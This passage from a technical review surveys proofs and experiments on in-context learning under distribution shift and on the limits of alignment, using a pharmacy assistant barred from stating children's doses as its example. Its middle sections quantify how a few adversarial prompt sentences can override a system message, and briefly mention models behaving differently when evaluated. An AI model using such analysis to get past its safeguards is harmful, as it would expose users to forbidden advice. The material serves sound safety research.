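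Two other papers allow broader changes. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, let the tasks change as well. They treat each task as a distribution of examples and measure the shift with a "lifted" Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions of tasks. This distance controls an added term in their error bound. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) instead limits how much more likely an input may be in testing than in training. With a looser limit, the theorem covers more test distributions, but its error bound shrinks more slowly.

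The error depends on more than a distance, however. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact error formula for a transformer with one layer of softmax attention, the standard rule for dividing attention among earlier tokens. Every training input is one of K perpendicular directions, and every test input is one of K others. A prompt contains each direction equally often, with noise-free outputs, and ends with one of them as the query. The model therefore only has to look up an answer that is already in the prompt.

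The trained model does this well for the training directions. But if all the test directions are perpendicular to the training ones, it spreads its attention evenly and answers every question with the average of the outputs in the prompt. The same failure can occur within the space that the training directions span, if the new input is in the direction of their average.

Deng and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, to judge how pairs of sentences from fiction relate logically, and tested it on other kinds of text. On government, telephone and *Slate* magazine text, the error rose as the passages became less similar to fiction. On a more distant dataset, the error fell, rose and fell again, so a larger distance does not always mean a larger error. BERT learned this task through training and not from examples in a prompt, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about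 in-context learning.

### A small example with an unfamiliar direction

Suppose a model has to use distance, weight and rainfall to predict how late a parcel will be. These inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every city has its own rule, and each prompt gives n noise-free examples from one city. In half the training cities the delay is a multiple of the distance alone, and in the other half it is a multiple of the weight alone. The multiples have the same distribution as each input.

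The model uses linear attention, a simplified form that theorists favour because they can solve it exactly. In effect, it estimates each coefficient by averaging output × input over the examples. The version with the lowest training error predicts

a × (distance estimate × distance + weight estimate × weight), with a = n/(n + 3)

It ignores rainfall, because no training city gave it a reason not to.

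Now take a new city whose three coefficients form an arrow of length 1, at an angle θ to the plane of distance and weight. A model that always answers zero has an expected squared error of 1. The trained model's error is

cos²θ · (1 − a)² + a² · (2 + cos²θ)/n + sin²θ

| Angle to the training plane | 27 examples | 297 examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
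| 30° | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1 |

The first row includes cities where distance and weight both matter, a combination absent from the model's training data. The model does as well on these cities as on the training cities. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a condition on the number of examples, n, for such combinations. Here the condition is n > 3/δ − 3 for a tolerance of δ, so the threshold is 27 examples when δ = 0.10.

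In the other rows, the term sin²θ does not depend on n, so a longer prompt cannot remove it. Ordinary least squares would recover all three coefficients from three examples in the prompt, but the trained model has learned to ignore rainfall.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove this pattern for linear attention in general. The model generalises throughout the span of its training tasks, including regions where it saw no tasks, and outside the span its error depends on the angle. In their experiments, the results extended to nonlinear transformers and nonlinear functions. Nobody knows what the directions are for a language model, so a developer cannot tell whether a new rule combines familiar ones or is like the rainfall in this example.

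### Why more varied pretraining can hurt

Real training data rarely omits a direction altogether. More often some directions vary a lot between tasks and others only a little. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, solve linear attention for this case. They describe the training and test tasks by two covariance matrices, which record how much the tasks vary along each direction, and the two matrices may differ in any way. The test error is then

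a baseline + average over directions of (test variance along the direction × price of the direction)

The baseline depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The coefficient for each direction depends on the training covariance, the noise, the prompt length, and the numbers of training tasks and sequences. When the number of training sequences exceeds the square of the input dimension, the directions weakest in training have the largest coefficients. Letey and colleagues conjecture that this also holds with less data. The formula is exact only as the dimension and the sample sizes go to infinity together.

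The paper measures misalignment by multiplying the variance in each direction by the error that each unit of variance adds, then summing over directions. It tested this measure on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and 20-dimensional inputs, a model its proofs do not cover. Across different test distributions, the rank correlation between the measure and the transformer's error was 0.99. A simpler measure, which multiplies the test covariance by the inverse of the training covariance, reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from knowing which directions varied little in training. A rank correlation shows only how well the measure orders test distributions by difficulty, not whether it predicts the size of the error.

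They also find that training on more distinct tasks lowers the error if the test tasks resemble the training tasks, but can raise it if the test tasks lie mostly along weak directions. This may be because the model learns more precisely which directions usually matter, and then discounts the others more heavily. Pretraining on the test distribution is not always best, either. When training tasks are scarce, a pretraining mixture that is more concentrated on the strongest directions than the test tasks are can give a lower test error.

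Training on more varied data is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle an unusual request well, such as a parent's question to the pharmacy. These results are also about regression. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of when general models can replace specialised ones, describes the evidence on pretraining distributions as covering narrower settings than in-context learning in general.

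### Rare tasks and heavy tails

Another way to prepare a model for unusual tasks is to make them less rare in pretraining. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study distributions with heavy tails, which give more probability to extreme tasks. They prove that, after T examples, the ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty about the task θ is at most of the order of

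ln(1/π(θ)) / T + (ln T) / T

where π(θ) is the density of the task in pretraining. They measure the uncertainty by a divergence between the data that different tasks generate.

For a task ten standard deviations from the mean, ln(1/π(θ)) is about 51 under a normal distribution and about 10 under a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, so the heavy-tailed mixture cuts the first term to about a fifth. If pretraining gives the task no density at all, the error does not vanish, as in the rainfall example.

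Heavy tails loosen a separate bound on the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on new tasks. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, but for heavy-tailed mixtures it grows quickly as the developer demands more confidence. With the same t-distribution, reducing the chance that the bound fails from 5% to one in a million takes 50,000 times as many tasks if the bound is to stay the same. With a normal distribution, it takes roughly a hundred times as many, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. Heavy tails add most to the number of tasks needed when the required confidence is high, as it would be for a safety guarantee.

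In experiments on linear regression with unlimited training tasks, light-tailed pretraining gave lower errors on test tasks close to the training mean, while heavy-tailed pretraining gave lower errors on distant ones. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed models lost their advantage. Azizian and Hasan's theory also predicts that a model needs more tasks when later items in a sequence depend strongly on earlier ones, as they do in text. In their simulations of random processes, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for a strongly dependent process and hardly changed it for a weakly dependent one.

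### What a developer would have to know

To put a number on any of these bounds for a commercial model, somebody has to supply the quantities in it.

| Quantity | Can anyone measure it for a commercial model? |
|---|---|
| Number and length of examples in the prompt | Yes, by counting |
| Distribution of prompts in use | Partly: the developer can sample its own traffic, which may change after testing |
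| Number of pretraining tasks | No: the provider can count documents and tokens, but text does not come divided into tasks |
| Density or covariance of the pretraining tasks | No, for the same reason |
| Distance between pretraining prompts and prompts in use | Only an estimate, by someone with access to both, and it depends on how they turn text into numbers |
| How sharply the model's answer can change | Only limits: tests show that it is at least some value, and the weights give a ceiling that may be far too high |
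| How sharply the ideal answer can change | No: it depends on the unknown mixture |
| Constants that the theorems leave unspecified | Not by measurement: someone would have to work them out from the proofs |

Even with the model's weights, a provider has no known efficient way to compute the sharpness of the model's answer exactly. Liu, Tan and colleagues point out that this computation is NP-hard even for a plain feed-forward network, and that tight upper limits are also difficult to obtain. They assume a limit instead of estimating one.

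The developer can sample the prompts in use. The pharmacy could collect customer messages and, with the provider's help, estimate how far they are from the pretraining text. It could also test the assistant on those messages without knowing any of the other quantities in the table.

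## Proofs about the worst prompt and about what a prompt cannot convey

Testing the pharmacy's assistant on ordinary messages reveals little about how it will respond to a customer determined to get a dose out of it. Some theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, some text can always override the system message. Others have proved that certain requests must fail, either because the prompt lacks the necessary information or because a safety rule excludes the answer the user wants. These theorems can't certify that a system message will work, but they rule out some guarantees where their assumptions hold.

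### A rare component that behaves badly

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) give every sentence a behaviour score between −1 and +1. Their framework, which they call Behavior Expectation Bounds, bounds the expected score of the model's next sentence. For the pharmacy, a sentence that states a child's dose could score −1 and any other sentence +1. A model that states a dose in 0.1% of its sentences then has an expected score of 0.998.

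Like the proofs about the pretraining mixture, the framework treats a model as a weighted average of sources. Wolf and colleagues sort the sources into a well-behaved component, P₊, and an ill-behaved one, P₋:

P(text) = α · P₋(text) + (1 − α) · P₊(text)

Three numbers describe the bad component:

- α is its weight before the model has read any prompt.
- β is the least evidence, in nats, that a further sentence of its own typical text provides for it on average, however much of that text came before.
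- γ is a negative number that its expected score never exceeds, whatever the prompt.

If α and β are positive, then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than

( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ) / β

sentences. Wies, Levine and Shashua are also among the authors, and the proof adapts their learnability argument so that the prompt drives out the well-behaved component.

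### The arithmetic of the mixture

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt favours the bad component by exactly 1 nat. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

The odds start at about one to a million, and n sentences multiply them by eⁿ. They become even when n = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, so about 14 sentences are enough. A system message can lower the odds. If it is e^L times as likely under the good component as under the bad one (a difference of L nats), the prompt needs about L more sentences.

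| Sentences favouring the bad component | Its weight with no system message | Its weight with a system message worth 5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000007% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.015% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.8% |
| 19 | 99.4% | 55% |
| 25 | 99.999% | 99.8% |

Most of the change happens within a few sentences. A developer who never tested more than five such sentences would see almost no violations and have no warning that nine more could make them the most likely outcome. Even a large reduction in α adds little protection. If further training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only seven more sentences to have the same effect.

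Wolf and colleagues prove that drawing n responses and returning the one with the best score adds only ln(n)/β to the sufficient length. If β is 1 nat per sentence, generating a thousand responses to every message adds about seven sentences.

Steering the model toward bad behavior is somewhat harder in a conversation, because the model's own replies become part of the prompt. While the good component dominates, those replies are evidence for it. The theorem for conversations therefore allows the user extra text roughly in proportion to the length of the replies.

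### What the theorem implies for a system message

Wolf and colleagues have a separate theorem for a model with a protective system message. It needs further assumptions, including limits on how strongly a sentence can favour the good component (β′ on average, with a variability of σ). For a system message of m sentences, the sufficient length grows by

(β′/β) · m + (σ/β) · √(m/δ) + 1

with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability refers to a system message drawn at random from the good component's own text, which is not how a developer writes one.

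The theorem gives a length of text that is sufficient to override the system message, and an appendix acknowledges that shorter prompts may exist. It therefore doesn't show, as the paper claims, that the overriding text must grow in proportion to the system message. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, a default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. With the values estimated for that model (β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35) and δ = 0.1, the theorem allows about 20 extra sentences for a ten-sentence system message.

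The pharmacy therefore can't use the formula to guarantee that a customer would need some minimum number of sentences. That guarantee would require a cap on how far any sentence can favour the bad component, and β is only an average over typical text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the good component must give at least one token a probability of 1/50,000 or less. If the bad component gave that token a probability near 1, the token alone would favour the bad component by 10.8 nats or more, and two such tokens would outweigh an α of one in a million.

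### Whether a trained model is such a mixture

Any distribution can be written as a mixture in infinitely many ways, so the first formula assumes very little. The theorem depends mainly on its assumptions about the bad component, which are strong.

With the pharmacy's scores, a negative γ means that after every prompt, even a question about Sunday opening hours, the bad component's next sentence states a child's dose more than half the time. No real source of text behaves like that. The proof only requires the component to behave badly after the prompts it constructs, so a weaker assumption would probably be enough.

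The requirement that α be positive is more important. The formula can hold only if

P(text) ≥ α · P₋(text)

for every text of every length. Recall the "uniform" assistant, which states a child's dose with probability one in a thousand whatever the message. A run of n such replies has a probability of 1/1,000ⁿ from this assistant, but more than 1/2ⁿ from the bad component. The ratio falls by a factor of at least 500 with each reply, so it eventually drops below any positive α. The uniform assistant therefore has no bad component in the theorem's sense. No text can raise its violation rate.

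The paper concludes that any alignment process that reduces a behaviour without removing it is unsafe against adversarial prompts. This follows if the model has a distinct bad component, but not merely because the behaviour has a positive probability. The theorem also requires the behaviour to become more likely as the text comes to resemble the bad component, which is a claim about how a particular model responds to context.

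The claim is plausible because language models do respond to context in roughly this way. Wolf and colleagues point out that pretraining text comes from many sources and that Llama models represent positive and negative statements in separate clusters. When they gave Llama 2 13B chat increasing amounts of text typical of an unwanted behaviour, its replies split into those that showed the behaviour and those that tried to avoid it, as one would expect of a mixture. The experiments tested low agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are matters of tone and opinion, and it is unclear whether the result would hold for a narrow factual rule such as the pharmacy's.

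The argument from sources is also weaker for a model that has had further training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards responses people prefer, can lower the weight of a bad source. But it could also change how the model continues that source's text, and then the old decomposition would no longer describe the model. Wolf and colleagues leave the decomposition of real models to future work.

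They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, since their estimate of β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before the training. If β increases fivefold, ln(1/α) must also increase fivefold to keep the sufficient length the same. For example, an α of one in a thousand would have to fall to one in 10¹⁵.

### Telling a small component from none

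For the behaviours they studied, Wolf and colleagues put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, which corresponds to weights from about one in 66 million to one in ten trillion. They put β between 5 and 20 nats per sentence. A prompt would then need between one and six sentences to reach even odds.

Nobody could find a component that rare by sampling without a prompt, because a tester would need about 200 million samples at the upper end of the range for α, and 32 trillion at the lower end, for a 95% chance of drawing from it once. Wolf and colleagues instead compared the chat model with a copy trained to show the unwanted behaviour, and fitted a line to the difference between the two, which shrank as both were given more text. They say the copy is only a stand-in, because nobody knows how to extract the true component. The fit also assumes that the chat model is a mixture, so it can't show that α is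 positive.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that the results of a finite set of tests may fit several explanations of a model's behaviour that differ outside the tests. This can happen if the behaviour can depend on cues that the model is being evaluated and the set of possible explanations is rich enough. For example, a model with α = 0 and one with α = 10⁻¹² could pass the same tests, but the theorem applies only to the second.

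Theory about averages doesn't help bound what the worst prompt can do. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest gain in average reward that alignment can achieve for a given KL divergence from the original model. A component with a weight of one in a million hardly affects that average, whether or not some prompt can bring it out.

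### Context limits and outside filters

The theorem allows prompts of any length, but a real model's context is limited. Wolf and colleagues suggest limiting prompt length as a possible guardrail. In principle a limit protects a model whose bad component is rare enough, but in practice the protection is slight. If the context holds 1,000 sentences and each shifts the log-odds toward the bad component by 1 nat, the component stays below even odds only if α is less than about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

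Limiting the length of customers' messages looks more useful. In the table above, a limit of five sentences keeps the weight at 0.015%, again assuming that no sentence is worth more than 1 nat. At 20 nats per sentence, the top of the estimated range, one sentence would be enough. The pharmacy would also have to start a new conversation after every message, or the customer could spread the text over several messages.

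A filter outside the model can change what users see more, because the theorem covers only the model and not the whole product. A separate program could read each reply and, if it states a child's dose, send a referral instead. The theorem about choosing the best of n responses doesn't cover this, because it assumes the system must return one of the n even if all of them are bad. Whether the filter works depends on the worst reply it fails to recognise, which is a separate question about the filter.

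Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that filters with limited computing power must let some harm through if training has made harmful outputs rarer but not impossible. Their evidence is weak because they label harm by keywords, their filters can only choose among the model's own outputs, and the harm rates they describe as levelling off were still falling slightly at the largest budget. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives limits on blocking undesirable prompts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

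### Different requests behind the same words

A prompt with no hostile text can still fail because it leaves something out. Mguni and colleagues treat the prompt as a channel of limited capacity. The user has a task in mind and writes a prompt, the system turns the prompt into an internal representation, and the response depends only on that representation. Tasks with the same representation get the same response, as in the pain-scale example.

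That example also puts a number on the loss. A patient's true severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the patient reports it on a ten-point scale, so each report covers a range of 0.1. The ideal prediction is a normal distribution centred on the true severity θ, with standard deviation σ. If the system centres its prediction on μ instead, the KL divergence from the ideal is

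(θ − μ)² / (2σ²)

The best μ is the middle of the reported range. The average squared distance from there to the true severity is 0.1²/12, or 1/1,200, so the average loss can't fall below

1 / (2400σ²)

This floor is 0.04 nats if σ is 0.1 and 4.2 nats if σ is 0.01. More data or a better model would not lower it, because it comes from the way the patient reports the pain. The developer may be able to change that. For example, a hundred-point scale would divide the floor by a hundred if patients could use one accurately.

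The general theorem considers K equally likely tasks, which together make up a share w of all requests. It assumes that no single way of answering can serve two of the tasks with an average loss below d. If at most B nats of information about the task reach the part of the system that answers, the user's average loss is at least

w · d · ( 1 − (B + ln 2)/ln K )

whenever this is positive. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can identify one of K possibilities from a given amount of information. With 1,000 tasks and 3 nats, the floor is just under half of w · d.

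People leave information out of their prompts, and the system may discard some of what they write. Either can limit B, but the length of a prompt rarely does, because even fifty tokens could in principle distinguish far more tasks than anyone will ever have. Mguni and colleagues therefore stress that a longer context doesn't remove the floor unless more information about the task gets through. They limit their conclusion to some families of tasks, so the theorem doesn't imply that every request has a floor.

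The formula gives no useful bound in the pharmacy's simplest case. Suppose half the customers who ask "How much ibuprofen can I give?" mean an adult and half mean a child. With K = 2, the floor is positive only if B < ln 2 − ln 2 = 0, which can never hold. Yet the two requests are identical, and the assumption about d already implies an average loss of at least d on them.

The assistant could ask who the medicine is for, and Mguni and colleagues suggest this kind of interaction as one remedy. The developer can also choose which mistakes the assistant makes, for example by instructing it in the system message to assume the patient is a child whenever the age is missing. This would cause many needless referrals, but no violations if the assistant always obeyed. The capacity floor limits how well a system can serve every user, but it doesn't prevent a violation rate of zero.

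Training has a similar bottleneck. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models human feedback as a channel of limited capacity and also uses Fano's inequality to derive a lower bound on error that more data can't reduce. An upper bound in the paper depends on the same capacity.

### When a safety rule excludes the ideal answer

The second lower bound from Mguni and colleagues holds even if the system understands the request perfectly. They assume safety rules restrict the system to a set of admissible answer distributions. The bound is the average, over requests, of the KL divergence from the user's ideal distribution to the closest admissible one. If this divergence is at least ε on a share b of requests, the bound is at least b · ε.

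In their example, a clinician wants the probability that a patient needs urgent care, and a cautious policy caps the probability that the system may give. If the correct figure is 80% and the cap is 50%, the loss is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats

If this happens in a tenth of cases, the floor is 0.019 nats. To remove it, the developer would have to change the cap.

In the pharmacy example, the rule creates this floor. Suppose a parent's ideal answer always states the dose, and the rule allows the assistant to state one with a probability of at most 0.1%. The loss for that parent is at least ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats, and with one such parent among every hundred customers the floor is 0.069 nats. A stricter rule raises the floor, and a rule that the assistant could never break would make it infinite. A developer who wants no doses stated should therefore expect a large loss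 by this measure. The theorem assumes that every answer is admissible, so it does not prove that the system obeys the rule.

Mguni and colleagues combine the floors with PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the gap between measured and true loss. If a developer samples M tasks and N cases of each, the penalties in these bounds shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√M and 1/√N, so a hundred times as many of both makes them about ten times smaller. The measured loss then approaches the true loss, but more testing doesn't lower the true loss, which can't be below the larger of the two floors. To calculate this loss, a tester also needs the user's ideal probabilities for each answer, which are rarely available.

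Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, find a related conflict between helping and preventing harm. They discuss the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, but their result does not assume a mixture. A defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests play a game, and an AI with more computing power publishes advice that both can read. In almost all such games, an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can find the best reply by solving a set of linear equations. An AI that always gives the defender full help must therefore also give the attacker full help in every game, unless it can tell the two apart.

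Full help creates the conflict, but partial help can avoid it. One of the paper's examples has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. The defender wins half the time whether the AI reveals everything or nothing, but three-quarters of the time if it reveals only the situations that help the defender. Developers can also vet users, as some already do for their most capable models. For the pharmacy, that would mean giving doses to verified pharmacists and referring everyone else.

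### Mistakes that are hard to predict

A good mistake bound may be too hard to calculate, even when nothing rules it out. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) applies this idea to restricted requests, which a model should answer only in a safe way. The paper uses online learning, a setting in which a learner makes one prediction at a time, sees the right answer and tries to make few mistakes overall.

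The central quantity is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best deterministic learner. Suppose the pharmacy counts customers as children below a whole-number age limit from 11 to 18, and the learner doesn't know which of the eight limits applies. An opponent can force three mistakes by asking about a 14-year-old, then a 12- or 16-year-old, then one more age, each time declaring the learner's answer wrong and halving the remaining limits. A learner who always gives the answer that fits most of the remaining limits never makes more than three mistakes, so the dimension is 3.

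Spelda and Stritecky treat each safe response as a set of tokens and a model's generation as a series of predictions about which tokens belong to that set. The best possible bound on the number of mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor for every class if the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. That hypothesis implies that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that make random choices.

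Spelda and Stritecky therefore argue that nobody can predict how many mistakes a model will make on a restricted request if they can only prompt the model and ask whether a given token belongs to a safe response, without seeing the safe responses themselves. They call this result "safety symmetry" because it applies equally to responsible users and attackers.

Spelda and Stritecky think this hardness partly helps safety. An attacker can't calculate in advance how to make the model contradict its safe responses, while a responsible developer can still test the model and fix the failures they find. The advantage disappears if attackers know the safe responses or have poisoned the training data. Poisoning also makes the hardness a problem for auditors, who have to look for harmful responses they can't predict. Spelda and Stritecky therefore recommend keeping the safe responses private, even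 when the public has helped choose the preferences behind them.

The hardness result is sound under its assumption, but applying it to safety is doubtful because it concerns the worst class of responses, and a particular model's safe responses may form an easy one. The dimension also never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of responses in the class, so for a million safe responses an ideal learner would make at most 19 mistakes. That bound is easy to compute, though a language model may not learn as well as the ideal learner.

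An attacker needs only one mistake and doesn't have to know how many the model would make. Trying prompts until one works doesn't require calculating the dimension. The argument is therefore consistent with Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because a prompt that works can exist, and someone can find it, even if nobody could have predicted the number of mistakes.

Spelda and Stritecky asked GPT-4o what follows from the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension, and counted a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe answer. With the paper attached, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both began their answers with that sentence, as predicted. These experiments add little, because they were single requests about a harmless question and show only that a model can quote a document it has been given.

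## Experiments on whether language models meet the assumptions of the proofs

Most proofs about in-context learning assume that a language model treats its prompt as a Bayesian would, weighing the tasks that could have produced the prompt and averaging their predictions. Researchers can't see the mixture of tasks in the pretraining data, but they can test the assumption indirectly by giving a model data from a known source, such as a biased coin.

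### Imagined coin flips

Suppose a Bayesian considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and then sees seven heads in ten flips. Bayes' rule gives the next flip a probability of 8/12, or 2/3, of landing heads. The Bayesian now imagines an eleventh flip, using that probability. If it lands heads, the prediction for the twelfth flip becomes 9/13, and if it lands tails, 8/13. The average prediction is

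(2/3) × (9/13) + (1/3) × (8/13) = 2/3

so it hasn't changed. A hundred imagined flips wouldn't change it either, because they contain no information about the real coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A language model can go through the same exercise, since each token it generates becomes part of its prompt. If its predictions drift on average, it is treating its own output as new evidence.

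Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models for this property. They gave models 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and sampled many continuations from each model. They checked whether the average flip stayed the same along the continuation, and whether a generated flip was as closely related to the next flip as to later ones. They compared the results with 95% confidence intervals from a Bayesian model.

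Most models stayed within the intervals in continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Models left the intervals more often in continuations of 100 flips. On other kinds of data, models failed even in short continuations. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated on numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on invented patient records that listed a symptom and a disease.

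The failures in long continuations are weaker evidence because errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations. Theorems about classification also concern only the next answer, so a model that drifts after generating 100 flips could still satisfy them.

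Falck and colleagues also checked whether a model's uncertainty shrinks as it sees more flips. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, which counts against theorems that guarantee a Bayesian rate of improvement. All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier.

### What a failure refutes

The martingale property holds for a Bayesian who assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, but it can fail when the assumed sources depend on order, as the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues do. A language model's predictions might drift on coin flips because the model accurately predicts web text, which contains many sequences of flips that people made up. A failure of the martingale property is therefore more of a problem for theorems that treat the examples as independent draws, such as Wakayama and Suzuki's, than for the pretraining mixture.

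It also bears on the assumption by Wies and colleagues that passages are nearly independent. Small departures from independence don't violate this assumption, since even on the strictest reading, a permitted c1 of 0.866 would let the probability of an outcome rise by a third or fall by a quarter.

Passing the test proves little, because a model that picks heads or tails at random and then repeats its choice forever passes perfectly. If it picks heads in 60% of runs, its average prediction for heads across runs stays at 60%.

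Kim, Lee and colleagues (*From Drift to Coherence*, 2026) ran a version of the test on two newer but small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and the researchers recorded the exact probability of each option. On a commonsense question, Llama's average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. *Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern in transformers trained specifically for Bayesian prediction.

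This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, in which short continuations passed and long ones failed. The results may differ because Falck and colleagues' models had already read 50 flips, while Kim and colleagues' models started without any answers.

The settled predictions were also less accurate. Llama answered 50% of a set of commonsense questions correctly after its predictions had settled, compared with 78% when it answered each question directly. When the researchers first put five independently sampled answers into the prompt, most of the drift disappeared and accuracy returned to 78%.

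Kim and colleagues prove an approximate version of the property. Under some conditions on training, if a model's predictions for different future steps differ by a KL divergence of at most ε, its average drift is at most a constant times √ε. A model that violates the property slightly is therefore still nearly consistent, though its answers can still be wrong.

### Older examples count for less

The proofs that a prompt identifies a task assume that evidence adds up over the examples. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested this on open models with sequences of 100 flips, in which the probability of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway. The models' predictions roughly followed a version of Bayes' rule in which older flips lose weight with each new one. The best fit kept 88% of the old weight at each step for Llama 3.1 8B, and 47% for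 the version trained to follow instructions.

At those rates, all past flips together count for at most 8.4 flips in the first model and 1.9 in the second. If evidence about tasks faded in the same way and each example supplied one nat of evidence, a prompt of any length could multiply the odds of the right task by at most about 4,400 for the first model and 6.5 for the second. The exponential convergence in Wies and colleagues' lemma would no longer hold. The martingale test would not detect this, because a learner that discounts old flips this way still has the martingale property.

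But the coin in Gupta and colleagues' experiment changed, so discounting the older flips was reasonable. With a fixed coin, the models' predictions moved closer to the true bias with more examples, though they didn't match it even after 100.

Written statements of the coin's bias worked less well. When the prompt stated how often a coin lands heads, models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was close to 0% or 100%. In Tong and colleagues' formula, an instruction multiplies the odds of the intended task by a single factor, which appears to have been close to 1 for the models without instruction training. This result is consistent with the formula, but it shows that a clear instruction can be weak evidence of the intended task.

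### What approximate agreement is worth

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exact Bayesians but argue that the difference costs little. Suppose a Bayesian gives heads a probability of 50% whatever the order of the earlier flips, while a model gives 40% for one order and 60% for another. The model's average over the two orders is exactly right, but either order alone has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the Bayesian prediction. Chlon and colleagues prove that the error always splits in this way:

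average divergence for one order = divergence of the order-averaged prediction + cost of using a single order

When the data come from the Bayesian's own model, these divergences add up to the language model's extra log loss over a whole sequence. After 256 flips, the divergence was 0.020 bits, or 0.014 nats, for Qwen2.5-7B and about half that for the 14B model. The researchers had mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions to avoid extreme probabilities. For a fair coin, 0.014 nats is the average extra log loss per flip from predicting heads with probability 58%.

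They trace the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. Small transformers trained without it gave nearly the same prediction for every order.

If the assumption fails only slightly, the guarantee on average log loss therefore still holds approximately. It does not bound the worst order, and at an average divergence of 0.014 nats, an inequality in the paper still allows typical differences of 17 percentage points between two orders. The guarantee is also too loose to rule out rare violations, because the pharmacy's assistant could state a forbidden dose in 1.4% of its replies at that divergence.

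### Training and reasoning

The assumption holds best when researchers construct the mixture themselves. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a small transformer on flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly from 0 to 1. They recovered its implicit beliefs by having it generate long sequences and recording the share of heads in each. The shares closely matched the even spread used in training when the prompt was empty, and the Bayesian posterior when the prompt contained five heads and 27 tails.

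Even in such experiments, the model doesn't always learn its training mixture. When there are enough different training tasks, transformers treat new prompts as if any task of that kind were possible, although the best predictor for the training data would consider only the training tasks. Aswadi and colleagues reproduce this result with balls drawn from urns, linear regression, and random sequences in which each item depends only on the one before. The result contradicts the assumption that pretraining reproduces the mixture accurately, but this failure is useful because the model can then handle tasks that have zero weight in the theorems.

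Pretraining on web text doesn't reliably make a model behave like an ideal Bayesian. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, tested whether Gemma-2 9B could infer a traveller's preferences from earlier choices and recommend one of three flights. Before further training, its recommendations matched those of an ideal Bayesian about as often as chance. Agreement rose to 69% after training on the travellers' true choices and to 84% after training on the Bayesian's recommendations. A developer could therefore train a model to come closer to the proofs' assumption on one kind of task, though 84% agreement is still far from the ideal predictor they require.

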